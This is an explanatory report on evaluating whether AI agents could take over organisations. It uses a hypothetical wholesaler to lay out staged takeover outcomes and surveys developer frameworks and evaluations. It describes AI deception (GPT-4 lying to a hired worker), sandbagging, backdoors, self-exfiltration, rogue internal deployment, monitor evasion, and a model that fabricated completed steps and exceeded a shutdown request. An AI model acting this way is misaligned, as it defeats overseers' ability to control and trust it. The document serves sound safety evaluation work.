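# Evaluating whether AI models could seize control of organisations

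## What it means for an AI model to seize control of an organisation

An AI model has seized control of an organisation if it directs the organisation's computers, money and people without any human's instruction, and the people entitled to run the organisation cannot readily regain control. The non-profit evaluator METR reported in its *Progress Report* (2026) that it knew of no AI system that had taken egregious steps towards long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Researchers still test for the possibility because, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, such an event becomes fully observable only afterwards, when containing it may no longer be possible. The evidence therefore comes mostly from exercises in which evaluators give a model part of the task of seizing control and observe how far it gets.

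Those exercises bear on three separate questions: whether the model could seize control of an organisation, whether it would try, and whether people or safeguards would stop it. Readers can easily mistake a worrying answer to one question for an answer to all three.

### A model, an agent and a wholesaler

A model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a paragraph of text, and produces an output, such as a reply. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, which store what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

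An agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, so that it can carry out tasks over many steps. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes agents in which an ordinary program sends the model a goal and a list of the kinds of action it can take. The model writes its next action. The program executes it, adds the result to the text and sends all of the text back to the model for the next step.

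Suppose a building-supplies wholesaler with 300 employees installs an agent in its finance office. The agent gets about what a new accounts clerk would get: an email address, a login to the accounting software, read access to the shared drive, authority to pay invoices up to £5,000 and a small server for running scripts. The finance director assigns its work each morning and reads a summary each evening.

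Capability means what a model can do when it tries and is well equipped, whether or not it has ever done it. The capabilities that matter here go well beyond bookkeeping. They include obtaining administrator access, keeping a plan going for three weeks, and writing a message that the warehouse manager would believe came from the finance director.

Propensity means how likely a model is to attempt something, given the chance. Suppose a payment is stuck, and an agent could release it using a colleague's password that was left in a shared file. Two equally skilled agents could differ in propensity, with one reporting the problem and the other using the password.

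Opportunity covers the access a model has and the safeguards it would have to overcome. At the wholesaler, that includes the £5,000 limit, the bank's requirement for a second signature on large transfers, and whether anybody reads the logs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) identifies three features of the setting: how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI system has for affecting the world, and what it has permission to do. Promoting the model to treasurer would change all of these immediately, but replacing it with a new model in the same role would not.

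Security staff think about human insiders in much the same way. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) draws on guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, which treats capability, opportunity and motivation as necessary precursors of harmful behaviour. Comparing the paper's RobotCorp case study with this guidance showed that the case study covered capability and opportunity but had little on motivation.

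Huang and colleagues quantified a similar idea. They used 29 tasks to score 13 models on misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion, then multiplied the three scores, so that a very low score on any one lowers the product. They compared the result with 400 simulated cases, counting a failure only when the model both completed a harmful objective and got past a monitor. The correlation was 0.84 across models and 0.57 across individual scenarios. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, yet GPT-5.2 failed less often. Some of the fit probably comes from the design, since each scenario combined traits that the tasks had already measured. The third factor also differs somewhat from opportunity, because getting past a monitor is a skill of the model, while opportunity depends on the employer and so varies between firms.

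### What there is to control

Control of a company is several things at once, and they can come apart.

Whoever holds the administrator accounts for the wholesaler's computer systems decides who can log in, what the logs record and which backups are kept. An agent with those accounts could lock out the staff within hours. But the staff could still unplug the servers, call in a security firm and take customers' orders by telephone for a week.

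Control of an organisation's money is harder to keep. An agent can order payments through the accounting software, but the cash is held at a bank, which answers to the people named on the account. Once the finance director calls the bank to freeze the account, the agent's login is of little use.

An agent could also gain control less visibly, through the information it gives the directors. Suppose it prepares the monthly figures and the directors have no other source for them. The directors keep all their powers but base their decisions on whatever the agent has written. The agent could then steer purchasing, hiring and its own budget without breaking into anything.

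Staff carry out instructions they believe to be legitimate, so an agent that can write convincingly in a manager's name also has some control over them. That control lasts until somebody checks with the manager in person.

Formal authority is the power to appoint, dismiss, sign and vote shares, as recognised by banks and courts. Company law generally allows only legal persons to be directors, so an AI agent would need someone to hold the office for it, knowingly or not. Directors who still have formal authority can use it to regain control of the rest of the company by freezing the account, replacing the computers and going to court. An agent that controls the systems but lacks this authority has carried out a serious break-in, which the company will probably survive. A test of hacking skill therefore covers only part of what seizing a company would take.

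Organisations matter partly because they combine resources that an uncontrolled agent would otherwise have to collect one by one. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) lists computing power, labour, finance, energy and physical infrastructure as resources such an agent might accumulate. It describes loss of control as a spectrum, with the compromise of a single institution towards one end and catastrophe at the other.

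### Control that people hand over, and control that people take

The wholesaler's owners might put the agent in charge, letting it set prices, choose suppliers and decide whom to hire. This may be unwise, but it is delegation rather than a seizure of control as long as the owners can undo it. They have lost control if the agent has arranged matters so that withdrawing its permissions doesn't end its access.

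*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes large-scale delegation to AI at the companies that build it. It distinguishes between doing research work, reviewing that work and deciding what to do next. The companies have delegated the first of these most. At Anthropic, the company's own model, Claude, writes more than 90% of the code that goes into the codebase. Review is increasingly delegated too. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them, which Pistillo and colleagues calculate is at most one in a million of all transcripts. Decisions are delegated least, and people still approve the consequential steps, such as releasing a model. But the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

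Delegation matters to an evaluator because the more control an organisation hands over, the less an agent would have to take and the fewer people would remain to notice. Some cases combine delegation and seizure. If the wholesaler's agent won its promotion by falsifying the results the owners relied on, it is still fair to call this seizure, even though every document is in order.

The case is different if a sales director orders the agent to lock the other directors out, because the AI helps to seize the company but a person ends up running it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) calls this misuse and contrasts it with misalignment, in which the AI system applies its abilities harmfully without anyone meaning it to. The same capability tests work for both, but the propensity tests differ, because a test for misuse checks whether the model refuses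 an order like the sales director's.

The boundary between human misuse of an AI and an AI seizing control is not always clear. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone could deliberately direct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe humans should have less of it. If the sales director's agent later stops responding to the sales director too, what began as misuse has become a seizure of control by the AI.

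### Loss of control and related terms

Loss of control means AI systems operating outside human control, with no clear way of regaining it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish an active form, in which AI systems act to undermine control, from a passive form, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. At the wholesaler, the passive form might take five years, by which time nobody on the staff would know how to price an order or check the books. The owners would be free to dismiss the agent at any time but unable to run the business without it. Evaluations of seizure concern the active form.

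Researchers define "loss of control" differently, which affects whether it counts as having already happened. Pistillo and colleagues include temporary losses, and they call loss of control "bounded" when it does significant damage but people can still contain it, perhaps at great cost. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. An incident that engineers ended within days could meet Pistillo and colleagues' definition but probably not Bengio and colleagues'.

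METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It can operate from inside the organisation. For example, the wholesaler's agent could use the firm's account with an AI developer to start extra sessions at night and do work that nobody assigned. A rogue deployment's robustness is how well it would survive an investigation or an effort to shut it down. This one would have very little robustness, because someone at the firm could notice the extra sessions on the bill and close the account.

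Self-exfiltration is a model copying its own weights to computers its developer does not control. The wholesaler's agent would struggle to do this, because most firms rent a model over the internet and the weights stay with the developer, so the agent would first have to break into another company. Agents working inside the developer are much closer to the weights. *Linkpost for Jan Leike on Self-Exfiltration* reproduces a rule of thumb from Leike, an AI safety researcher, that whether you control a model depends on whether it is running on your servers. Once it runs on someone else's, you depend on that person's cooperation, and copies are so easy to make that finding every one is likely impossible.

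Autonomous replication is a model creating and maintaining running copies of itself without human help. Kinniment and colleagues paired it with adaptation and required four abilities: making money, buying computing power, installing and improving itself on new machines, and changing approach when a plan fails. They did not require the model to escape from its developer, because they wanted a test that would still be meaningful if the model's weights were leaked or stolen.

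These events can happen separately. Stolen weights soon stop running if there is no money to pay for compute. A population of copies might pay for its compute through freelance work without controlling any organisation, while a single agent that never copied itself could, in principle, end up running the wholesaler.

### Where the tests came from

Early tests examined whether models could replicate themselves. In March 2023 OpenAI's safety document, the *GPT-4 System Card*, described tests by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit to which OpenAI had given early versions of GPT-4. ARC could not train the model further for these tests and did not have the version that OpenAI eventually released. The tasks included running a phishing attack on a particular person, setting up a language model on a new server and hiring people online for small jobs. When one hired worker asked whether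 the customer was a robot, the model falsely replied that it had a vision impairment. Overall, ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown in the real world.

ARC's evaluation team, ARC Evals (later METR), said it chose to test whether models can replicate on their own because a model that cannot is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and because anyone can check this ability by experiment. If a model could replicate, its developer would need some other argument for safety, such as strong security or good evidence about the model's behaviour.

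"Model evaluation for extreme risks", published in May 2023 by Shevlane and colleagues from AI developers, universities and policy institutes, divides evaluations into two kinds that the field still uses. Dangerous capability evaluations examine whether a model could cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations examine whether it has the propensity to do so. The paper's list of dangerous capabilities includes "self-proliferation", which covers breaking out of a local environment, earning revenue and buying computing power to operate many other AI systems. To combine the two kinds of evaluation, the paper proposes treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy a capable model. Both kinds of evaluation concern the model itself, and the paper deliberately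 leaves the riskiness of particular settings, which is most of what opportunity means, to other work.

The ARC team published its fuller study that December. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave them 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password in a file system to phishing and retraining a small language model. When an agent refused, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a statement of agreement so the run could continue, because the researchers wanted to measure ability rather than willingness. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing task, one agent mistakenly researched a stranger who shared the target's name. The researchers had picked tasks they thought easier than real replication, so the failures were good evidence that these agents could not replicate. They were weaker evidence about the underlying models, because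 better tools or further training might turn the same models into more capable agents. The researchers did not think the tests could rule out replication by the next generation of models.

The question became practical in 2026, when many agents were working inside AI companies with employee-like permissions (about 30,000 at a time at Anthropic in August). The first real incidents that Pistillo and colleagues class as bounded loss of control also occurred that year. METR judged that agents inside four leading developers in February and March 2026 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, though not highly robust ones.

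## Defining the outcomes that an evaluation must rule in or out

Evaluators can test whether a model "could take over a company" only after they define the phrase in terms of particular events. If a wholesaler's AI agent obtained the IT manager's password and used it for two days until the manager changed it, one evaluator might call that a short takeover and another a minor security incident. Further testing wouldn't settle the disagreement. They could avoid it by agreeing beforehand on an event that either happens or doesn't, such as the agent opening a payroll file that its own login doesn't give it access to.

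The choice of event also determines what a result can show. If an agent reliably fails at something that every takeover requires, that is good evidence against takeover, even if the evaluator tested nothing else. If it succeeds, the evaluator has learned only that the agent can meet that one requirement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties on AI risk, makes the same point about the company's own tests. Some can help rule out that a model has reached a danger threshold, but a model that passes them has not necessarily reached it.

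### Anthropic's eight pathways

Anthropic has broken the question down in a series of published reports on how much catastrophic risk its models pose. The concern is that a model with extensive access inside an organisation might exploit, manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives priority to very large increases, such as a rise of half or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. It excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people.

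Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, lists eight pathways by which this could happen, and the company used the same eight in August.

| Pathway | What the model would do | Effect on control |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | Hold back effort across a wide range of safety work | People stay in charge but learn less than they think |
| Targeted undermining of safety research | Sabotage particular safety projects | People stay in charge but may trust false results |
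| Code backdoors | Leave hidden weaknesses in code for later misaligned models | Could prepare a later seizure |
| Poisoned training data | Corrupt the data that will shape future models | Could prepare a later seizure |
| Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation | Copy its weights to outside computers and run there | The developer loses control of the model |
| Persistent rogue internal deployment | Keep running inside the developer without permission | The model directs some of the developer's resources |
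| Undermining research at other AI developers | Interfere with the work of another well-funded laboratory | The model influences a second company |
| Undermining decisions in major governments | Distort what officials know or decide | The model influences a state |

Rogue internal deployment comes closest to seizing an organisation, because the agents involved already use the developer's computers for purposes nobody approved. After self-exfiltration, the developer still has its offices, its bank account and its own copy of the weights, but it can no longer stop the escaped copy by switching off its own machines. The pathways through other developers and governments mostly involve control through information. For example, a model that drafts a ministry's briefings could shape the ministry's decisions without replacing any officials.

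An evaluation concerned only with seizure should still cover sabotage through backdoors and poisoned data, even though people remain in charge throughout the sabotage pathways. One model could use either method to help a later model take control, and neither model would pass a test of the whole sequence.

The pathways also differ in how long the model has to work reliably. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) argued that its evidence gave strong reassurance against harms that need long, reliable execution while evading detection, but less against harms that could follow from a single action. A rogue deployment has to survive for weeks, while a backdoor might need only one code change that no reviewer notices. Evidence that a model fails at long tasks is therefore reassuring about rogue deployments, but much less so about backdoors.

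A pathway leads to harm only if the model attempts the action and succeeds. Anthropic therefore estimates the chance of an attempt separately from the chance that it would get past monitoring and security. (Its overall rating for this kind of risk rose from "very low" to "low" in August, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).) The same distinction applies to the wholesaler, where refusing to use the IT manager's password is a different result from trying to use it and failing, even though the payroll file stays closed in both cases.

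### How severe and how lasting

Stix and colleagues (2025) sort losses of control by severity, meaning how many people they affect and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the consequences. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, set out the three degrees that result:

- **Deviation** has low severity and low persistence. An agent uses a colleague's password to release a stuck payment, and the IT staff cut off its access that afternoon.
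- **Bounded loss of control** has high severity and low persistence. Agents shut down a national supermarket chain's ordering system, and engineers need four days to get it back.
- **Strict loss of control** has high severity and high persistence. Agents run a country's electricity network and nobody can dislodge them.

This scheme names only three of the four combinations of high and low severity and persistence. It omits low severity with high persistence, which is where the wholesaler belongs. If an agent took over the firm permanently, the owners and 300 employees would suffer, but the effect on the country would be small. A rogue deployment that has survived for months without yet damaging anything also belongs there. This combination matters to evaluators because an agent that nobody can remove has time to become more dangerous. It seems better to record severity and persistence separately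 than to force every result into one of the three degrees.

Severity also depends heavily on which organisation the agent is in. Permanent control of a building-supplies firm is a disaster for the firm, but the same control of a leading AI developer could affect every later model the company trains. This is presumably why Anthropic's pathways name only AI developers and governments.

### Why a list of abilities is not enough

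Another way to divide the question is by the properties a dangerous model would need. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies for evidence of eight such properties: agency, autonomous replication, persuasion, strategic deception, self-preservation, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and of its situation), reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in how a task is marked) and goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a goal the developers did not intend when in new situations).

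Such a list helps an evaluator decide what to look at, but it makes a poor set of pass criteria. It mixes capabilities, such as persuasion, with properties that are closer to propensities, such as self-preservation. The properties are also vague, so the verdict can depend on how strictly the evidence is scored. When Uuk and colleagues scored the studies of situational awareness strictly, they rated the property "highly implausible" in the models tested, but generous scoring could shift the rating to "weakly plausible". An outcome at the wholesaler depends less on scoring, because the warehouse manager either releases the stock or keeps it, whatever a test of general persuasiveness finds.

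### Thresholds in company frameworks

The large developers publish frameworks that define how dangerous a model must become before it requires extra safeguards. These thresholds are the closest thing to official pass criteria, and they differ considerably between companies.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (effective 8 July 2026) sets a threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. A system meets it if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Together these must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. A company could therefore cross the threshold without training a new model, by relying more on an existing one or giving it more access. Anthropic recommends that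 developers past this threshold make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out such sabotage. It says it expects to meet this standard itself but can't guarantee it.

Another Anthropic threshold concerns automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automation plausibly helps to double the pace of AI progress. This threshold is relevant to seizing control of a company because, as Anthropic notes, AI systems at this level might do much of the analysis behind Anthropic's own risk assessments. Anthropic recommends that developers then consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence. An organisation in that position has the same problem as the wholesaler with its monthly figures, on a much larger scale.

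OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets "High" and "Critical" levels. The company does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development. These levels do not cover the abilities most relevant to seizing control. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* places long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication and the undermining of safeguards in "research categories", for which OpenAI was still developing threat models and tests.

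Cybersecurity does have a Critical level, and on 1 September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to meet it. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing each stage. This ability is relevant to controlling a company's computers, but not directly to controlling its money or formal authority.

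Even this fairly concrete threshold left room for dispute. After OpenAI models autonomously hacked another company in July, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) reported experts' view that those models may already have crossed one of OpenAI's red lines. People can disagree about whether one incident demonstrates a general ability, and there would have been less room for dispute if the threshold had named the kind of incident that would count.

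The *Frontier Governance Framework*, dating from May 2026, is more direct about loss of control. It defines this as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and sorts models into three tiers:

- At **tier 1**, a model reliably completes complex tasks of many steps, though below expert level, and deceives only in narrow situations that testers have set up.
- At **tier 2**, it roughly matches a human expert on long tasks and can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works).
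- At **tier 3**, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control. The examples include acquiring resources against active countermeasures.

OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, apart from the parts about AI improving itself. The tiers describe the model without considering its job, so a model would stay in the same tier whether it worked at the wholesaler or inside OpenAI. Anthropic's threshold could give different results for the two jobs.

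OpenAI's wording may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described another framework the company was preparing, for the structured safety arguments it believes it should make before continuing a frontier training run.

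Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, puts misalignment in the same domain as machine-learning research. It sets critical capability levels for the research, but only a "tracked" level, a new category, for stealth and situational awareness. The previous version, from September 2025, set levels for when a model reasons well enough about means and ends to potentially undermine human control if nobody added safeguards. Google DeepMind described those levels as exploratory and gave no explicit criteria for how much risk it would accept. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the new version an improvement overall, but objected that it still relies on the company's internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

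European rules are firmer on loss of control than some of these policies are. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, lists it among four systemic risks that developers must assess and mitigate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also serves as its public summary of how it does this, and covers loss of control alongside cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI sets the tiers it uses to assess loss of control under the Code.

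OpenAI's definition of loss of control also covers autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. An agent that stole £5,000 from the wholesaler would seem to meet this definition. But the framework is meant for severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. Evaluators who want to know whether an agent could seize an ordinary firm will have to write their own criteria.

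### From first access to lasting control

For the wholesaler, evaluators could build a replica of the firm with simulated money and people playing the staff, the bank and the courts. Each of the illustrative criteria below describes an outcome that an observer could confirm, regardless of how the agent brought it about.

| Stage | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | The agent correctly reports the contents of a dummy payroll file that its login does not open |
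| Access that outlasts permission | The finance director cancels the agent's login, and a day later the agent changes a record in the accounts |
| Control of the computers | For 24 hours the agent decides who can log in, and the IT manager cannot overrule it |
| Resources of its own | The agent spends £10,000, or runs a server for a week, without approval from anyone at the firm |
| Control of decisions | The directors sign a contract that the evaluators gave the agent as a target, while a second group of directors with accurate figures rejects it |
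| Formal authority | The bank accepts instructions from a person acting for the agent, over the real directors' objections |
| Lasting control | The directors know what has happened and spend 30 days trying to recover the firm, with help from the bank, a security company and the courts, but the agent still decides who logs in and where the money goes |

An agent can reach these stages out of order. One that prepares the monthly figures, for example, might control the directors' decisions before it opens any forbidden file. An agent can also gain lasting control without completing every earlier stage, so its failure at one of them rules out a takeover only if the evaluators can explain why it could not succeed without that stage.

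Only the final criterion tests for seizure itself. It requires people to resist, and the result depends on how long they do. Thirty days is a guess at how long a wholesaler could trade before its customers went elsewhere, and an evaluator testing a hospital or a bank would need to justify a different figure.

Evaluators should also record what happens after a failure, because it can change the overall result more than the pass rates do. Suppose a takeover takes five stages and the agent has an independent 80% chance of passing each. If staff shut it down after any failure, it completes all five about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Now suppose that nobody notices failures and the agent gets three independent tries at each stage. Its chance of passing a given stage rises to 99.2%, and its chance of completing all five to about 96%, although it is no more skilled. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent,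 since an agent that fails once may fail again for the same reason, but readers can't tell these two situations apart if a report gives only the pass rates.

Evaluators can use the same criteria to assess capability, propensity and opportunity. To measure capability, they equip the agent well and tell it to reach the stage being tested. To measure propensity, they give it ordinary accounting work and see whether it reaches that stage without being told to. To assess opportunity, they run the exercise with and without the firm's safeguards, which indicates how much the safeguards help to prevent that outcome.

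### Outcomes missing from the list

Anthropic's list of pathways has changed with almost every report. It had nine in October 2025, including one for leaks that the company later dropped, and eight in February 2026. The April 2026 report used six, leaving out pathways through outside organisations because only a small group of customers had access to the model. The August report went back to eight. Some of these changes sensibly reflect how each model is used, but the changes also suggest that nobody has a final list.

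In August Anthropic argued that the risk from pathways outside its eight was low, largely because its staff had thought hard about the possibilities and found only these. That is some evidence, but a very capable model might find a route the staff didn't imagine. Bengio and colleagues conclude that tests before release cannot anticipate every way a system will fail. One of their examples is that rephrasing a harmful request has been enough to get past a model's safety training.

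Defining stages by outcome helps with this problem. If the agent can still alter the accounts after the director has cancelled its login, it passes the stage, whether or not anyone foresaw how it would do so. But the definitions can still miss some forms of control. An agent that controlled the wholesaler's only cement supplier could dictate prices and delivery dates to the wholesaler without meeting any criterion in the table, because the evaluators limited the test to the wholesaler itself.

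The criteria do not cover gradual dependence, because it involves nothing unauthorised. Uuk and colleagues' review and Anthropic's pathways also leave it out. The wholesaler's staff could forget how to run the firm without an agent even if that agent failed every stage in the table. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers worry weakened decision-making skills could leave people less able to oversee AI in critical sectors, but regard such society-wide effects as highly speculative.

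To measure dependence, evaluators have to test the firm. Bengio and colleagues mention one option, the "reliance drill", in which an organisation checks whether its staff rely too heavily on AI. The wholesaler could switch the agent off for a week and see whether the staff can still price orders, pay suppliers and close the books. The result would matter for seizure too, since the 30-day recovery in the last stage depends on somebody at the firm still knowing how to run it.

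## Planning tests before a model is used or released

After defining the outcomes, an evaluator must decide when to test, which version of the model to test, how much time and computing power to use, and what result would stop people from using the model. Poor choices can make a well-built test nearly worthless, for instance if the results arrive after the model has the firm's passwords.

### Why release is a late point

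AI developers often use a new model themselves well before release, so unlike most products, it could do serious harm before customers have it. Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, before any customer had it. Anthropic said they used the model as an autonomous agent for research, training and security work, sometimes with little human involvement. The model had no permission to manage access controls, but it could take most of the actions in Anthropic's risk pathways. The company said it could not rely on limited permissions to rule out any of those pathways. A rogue deployment could therefore begin before release, at one of the few companies where it would matter most.

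Testing can start during training, while the developer can still change course. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes testing practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. It includes early indicators that take few resources to measure, such as how well a model predicts the next words of scientific text. A low score at this stage is weak evidence of safety, because later training may bring out abilities that an unfinished model cannot yet use.

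The developer can next test the model just before staff start using it. This is the last chance to find a problem before the model has real permissions. Tests before public release come later, and they matter most when release is hard to reverse, as when a developer publishes the weights.

Evaluators also need to test periodically, because a company can give an unchanged model new tools and permissions. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes assessing a developer's internal agents, including whether they could cause serious harm without being caught. An outside evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to do this. Without it, METR has to wait until a model is public, as it did with several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

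### Anthropic's 24-hour review

With earlier models, Anthropic let staff use a new version as soon as tests during training looked acceptable. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour review, during which only a small group could use the model and nobody could run it in the company's agentic tools.

Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick checks in parallel. In one, another model put Mythos Preview through simulated scenarios, and staff then repeated the check while suppressing Mythos Preview's recognition that it was being tested. They also replayed a week of real coding requests from employees, checked for deliberate underperformance, and tried to get Mythos Preview to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. Research leaders read the findings before lifting the block.

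The reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The model refused to steal weights or keys, even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor flagging them, and it sometimes invented steps it had not carried out.

The worst behaviour appeared only afterwards, when staff used the model under monitoring. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one, a user asked the model to end a single evaluation job, and it shut down others as well. Anthropic was fairly confident that the model was recklessly trying to finish its tasks rather than pursuing a hidden goal.

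Anthropic gave several reasons why the review had missed this behaviour. The automated auditor struggled to fake very long working sessions, a small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of real use, and the short deadline led reviewers to focus on blatant failures. Many of the worst behaviours were also rare. If a behaviour occurs in one session out of 10,000, and the audit provokes it no more often than ordinary work does, Anthropic's full automated audit of 2,300 sessions would have about a 79% chance of missing it. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require about 30,000 sessions. Auditors can improve these odds by designing scenarios that provoke bad behaviour, but only if they guess correctly what provokes it.

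Anthropic said it would repeat the review for future models, rehearse it on earlier versions and run more of the tests inside the tools its staff use. More time alone would probably not have solved the problem, because a week of short simulated sessions would still not have tested long sessions.

### Which version, and with which safeguards

Developers keep changing a model until release, and sometimes afterwards, so an evaluator may test a version that nobody will use. For its 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR observed an early version about seven weeks before release. The UK AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the early version of Mythos Preview it first tested and the final one. Testing early leaves more time to act on the results but gives a less accurate picture of the final model. A sensible compromise is to run the full set of tests early and repeat the most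 informative ones on the final version.

The evaluator must also choose whether to leave the safeguards on. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. If Fable refuses a hacking task, the evaluator learns something about the safeguards but little about what the model could do without them.

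Capability tests should therefore use a version without safeguards if the developer will provide one. Propensity tests should use the version that people will use, with its usual instructions and tools. The wholesaler can buy only the finished product, so it can run the propensity tests itself but must depend on others for the full capability results.

### Access, time and computing power

Some models need more testing than others. The Frontier Model Forum describes three approaches. An evaluator can compare a new model with an older one already judged safe, test whether the new model can do something that a harmful plan would require, or simulate a large part of the plan from end to end. Comparing models takes the least effort, but it does not work for a model that is clearly more capable than its predecessors.

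METR's 2024 protocol for testing autonomous AI systems is still a useful guide to what a thorough evaluation needs. METR designed it so that a small team could complete it in about a month for a few million dollars. The team first improves the agent's instructions and tools on practice tasks until another team could not quickly and predictably do better. It then runs the agent on separate test tasks. Someone reads the failed attempts to check that the agent failed because the task was difficult, not because the test was broken.

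The protocol's computing budget for each task was at least twice the cost of the human labour the agent would replace. If an IT contractor charging £60 an hour needs eight hours to take over a replica of the wholesaler's network, the agent should get at least £960 of computing for each attempt. An agent given only £20 of computing may fail because the budget is too small, even if it is capable of the task.

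Outside evaluators in 2026 often had much less time than the protocol provided for. For METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic gave METR 10 business days of access over the internet, and METR used five tasks. METR had the same number of days for its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, which relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. Such information can be very valuable, but conclusions based on it depend on the developer being accurate and candid.

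Deeper access has a different drawback, because evaluators may not be able to publish what they see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive internal data. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR knew more than it had in the 10-day evaluations, but readers could check less of its reasoning.

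### Choosing a human baseline

Evaluators usually judge how hard a task is by timing people. The 2024 protocol sorted tasks into seven levels, each covering tasks four times as long as those in the level below. To score an agent, the evaluator adds up its average success rates at each level, then raises 4 to the power of that total to get a number of minutes. METR gave hypothetical examples, including these two:

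| Time a human needs | Agent A succeeds | Agent B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 4–15 minutes | 94% | 70% |
| 15–60 minutes | 80% | 60% |
| 1–4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4–16 hours | 10% | 40% |
| 16–64 hours | 0% | 30% |
| 64–256 hours | 0% | 20% |
| **Total** | **3.34** | **3.7** |
| **Score** | **1.7 hours** | **2.8 hours** |

The agents' scores are fairly close, but the agents pose very different risks of seizing control. Agent B fails many ten-minute tasks, yet it completes a fifth of the tasks that would take a person weeks. With ten independent, unnoticed tries at one of these long tasks, it would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, while Agent A would have almost no chance. Evaluators should therefore publish the success rate at each task length as well as the combined score.

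METR now usually reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a given success rate, often 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. This is easier to interpret, but METR acknowledged in 2024 that the time a person needs is not a very good guide to how hard a task is for a model, or to how dangerous success would be. For example, persuading the warehouse manager to release some stock might take a person five minutes.

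### METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

By the middle of 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too easy for the best models. In its June 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR used 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview, and it solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions. On a separate open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and gave too much weight to the wrong information.

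These mistakes did not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. To set one, an evaluator needs tasks that the model consistently fails because they are too hard for it, and METR did not have enough of them ready. Occasional failures from misread instructions are weak evidence of a limit, since the model might succeed with clearer instructions.

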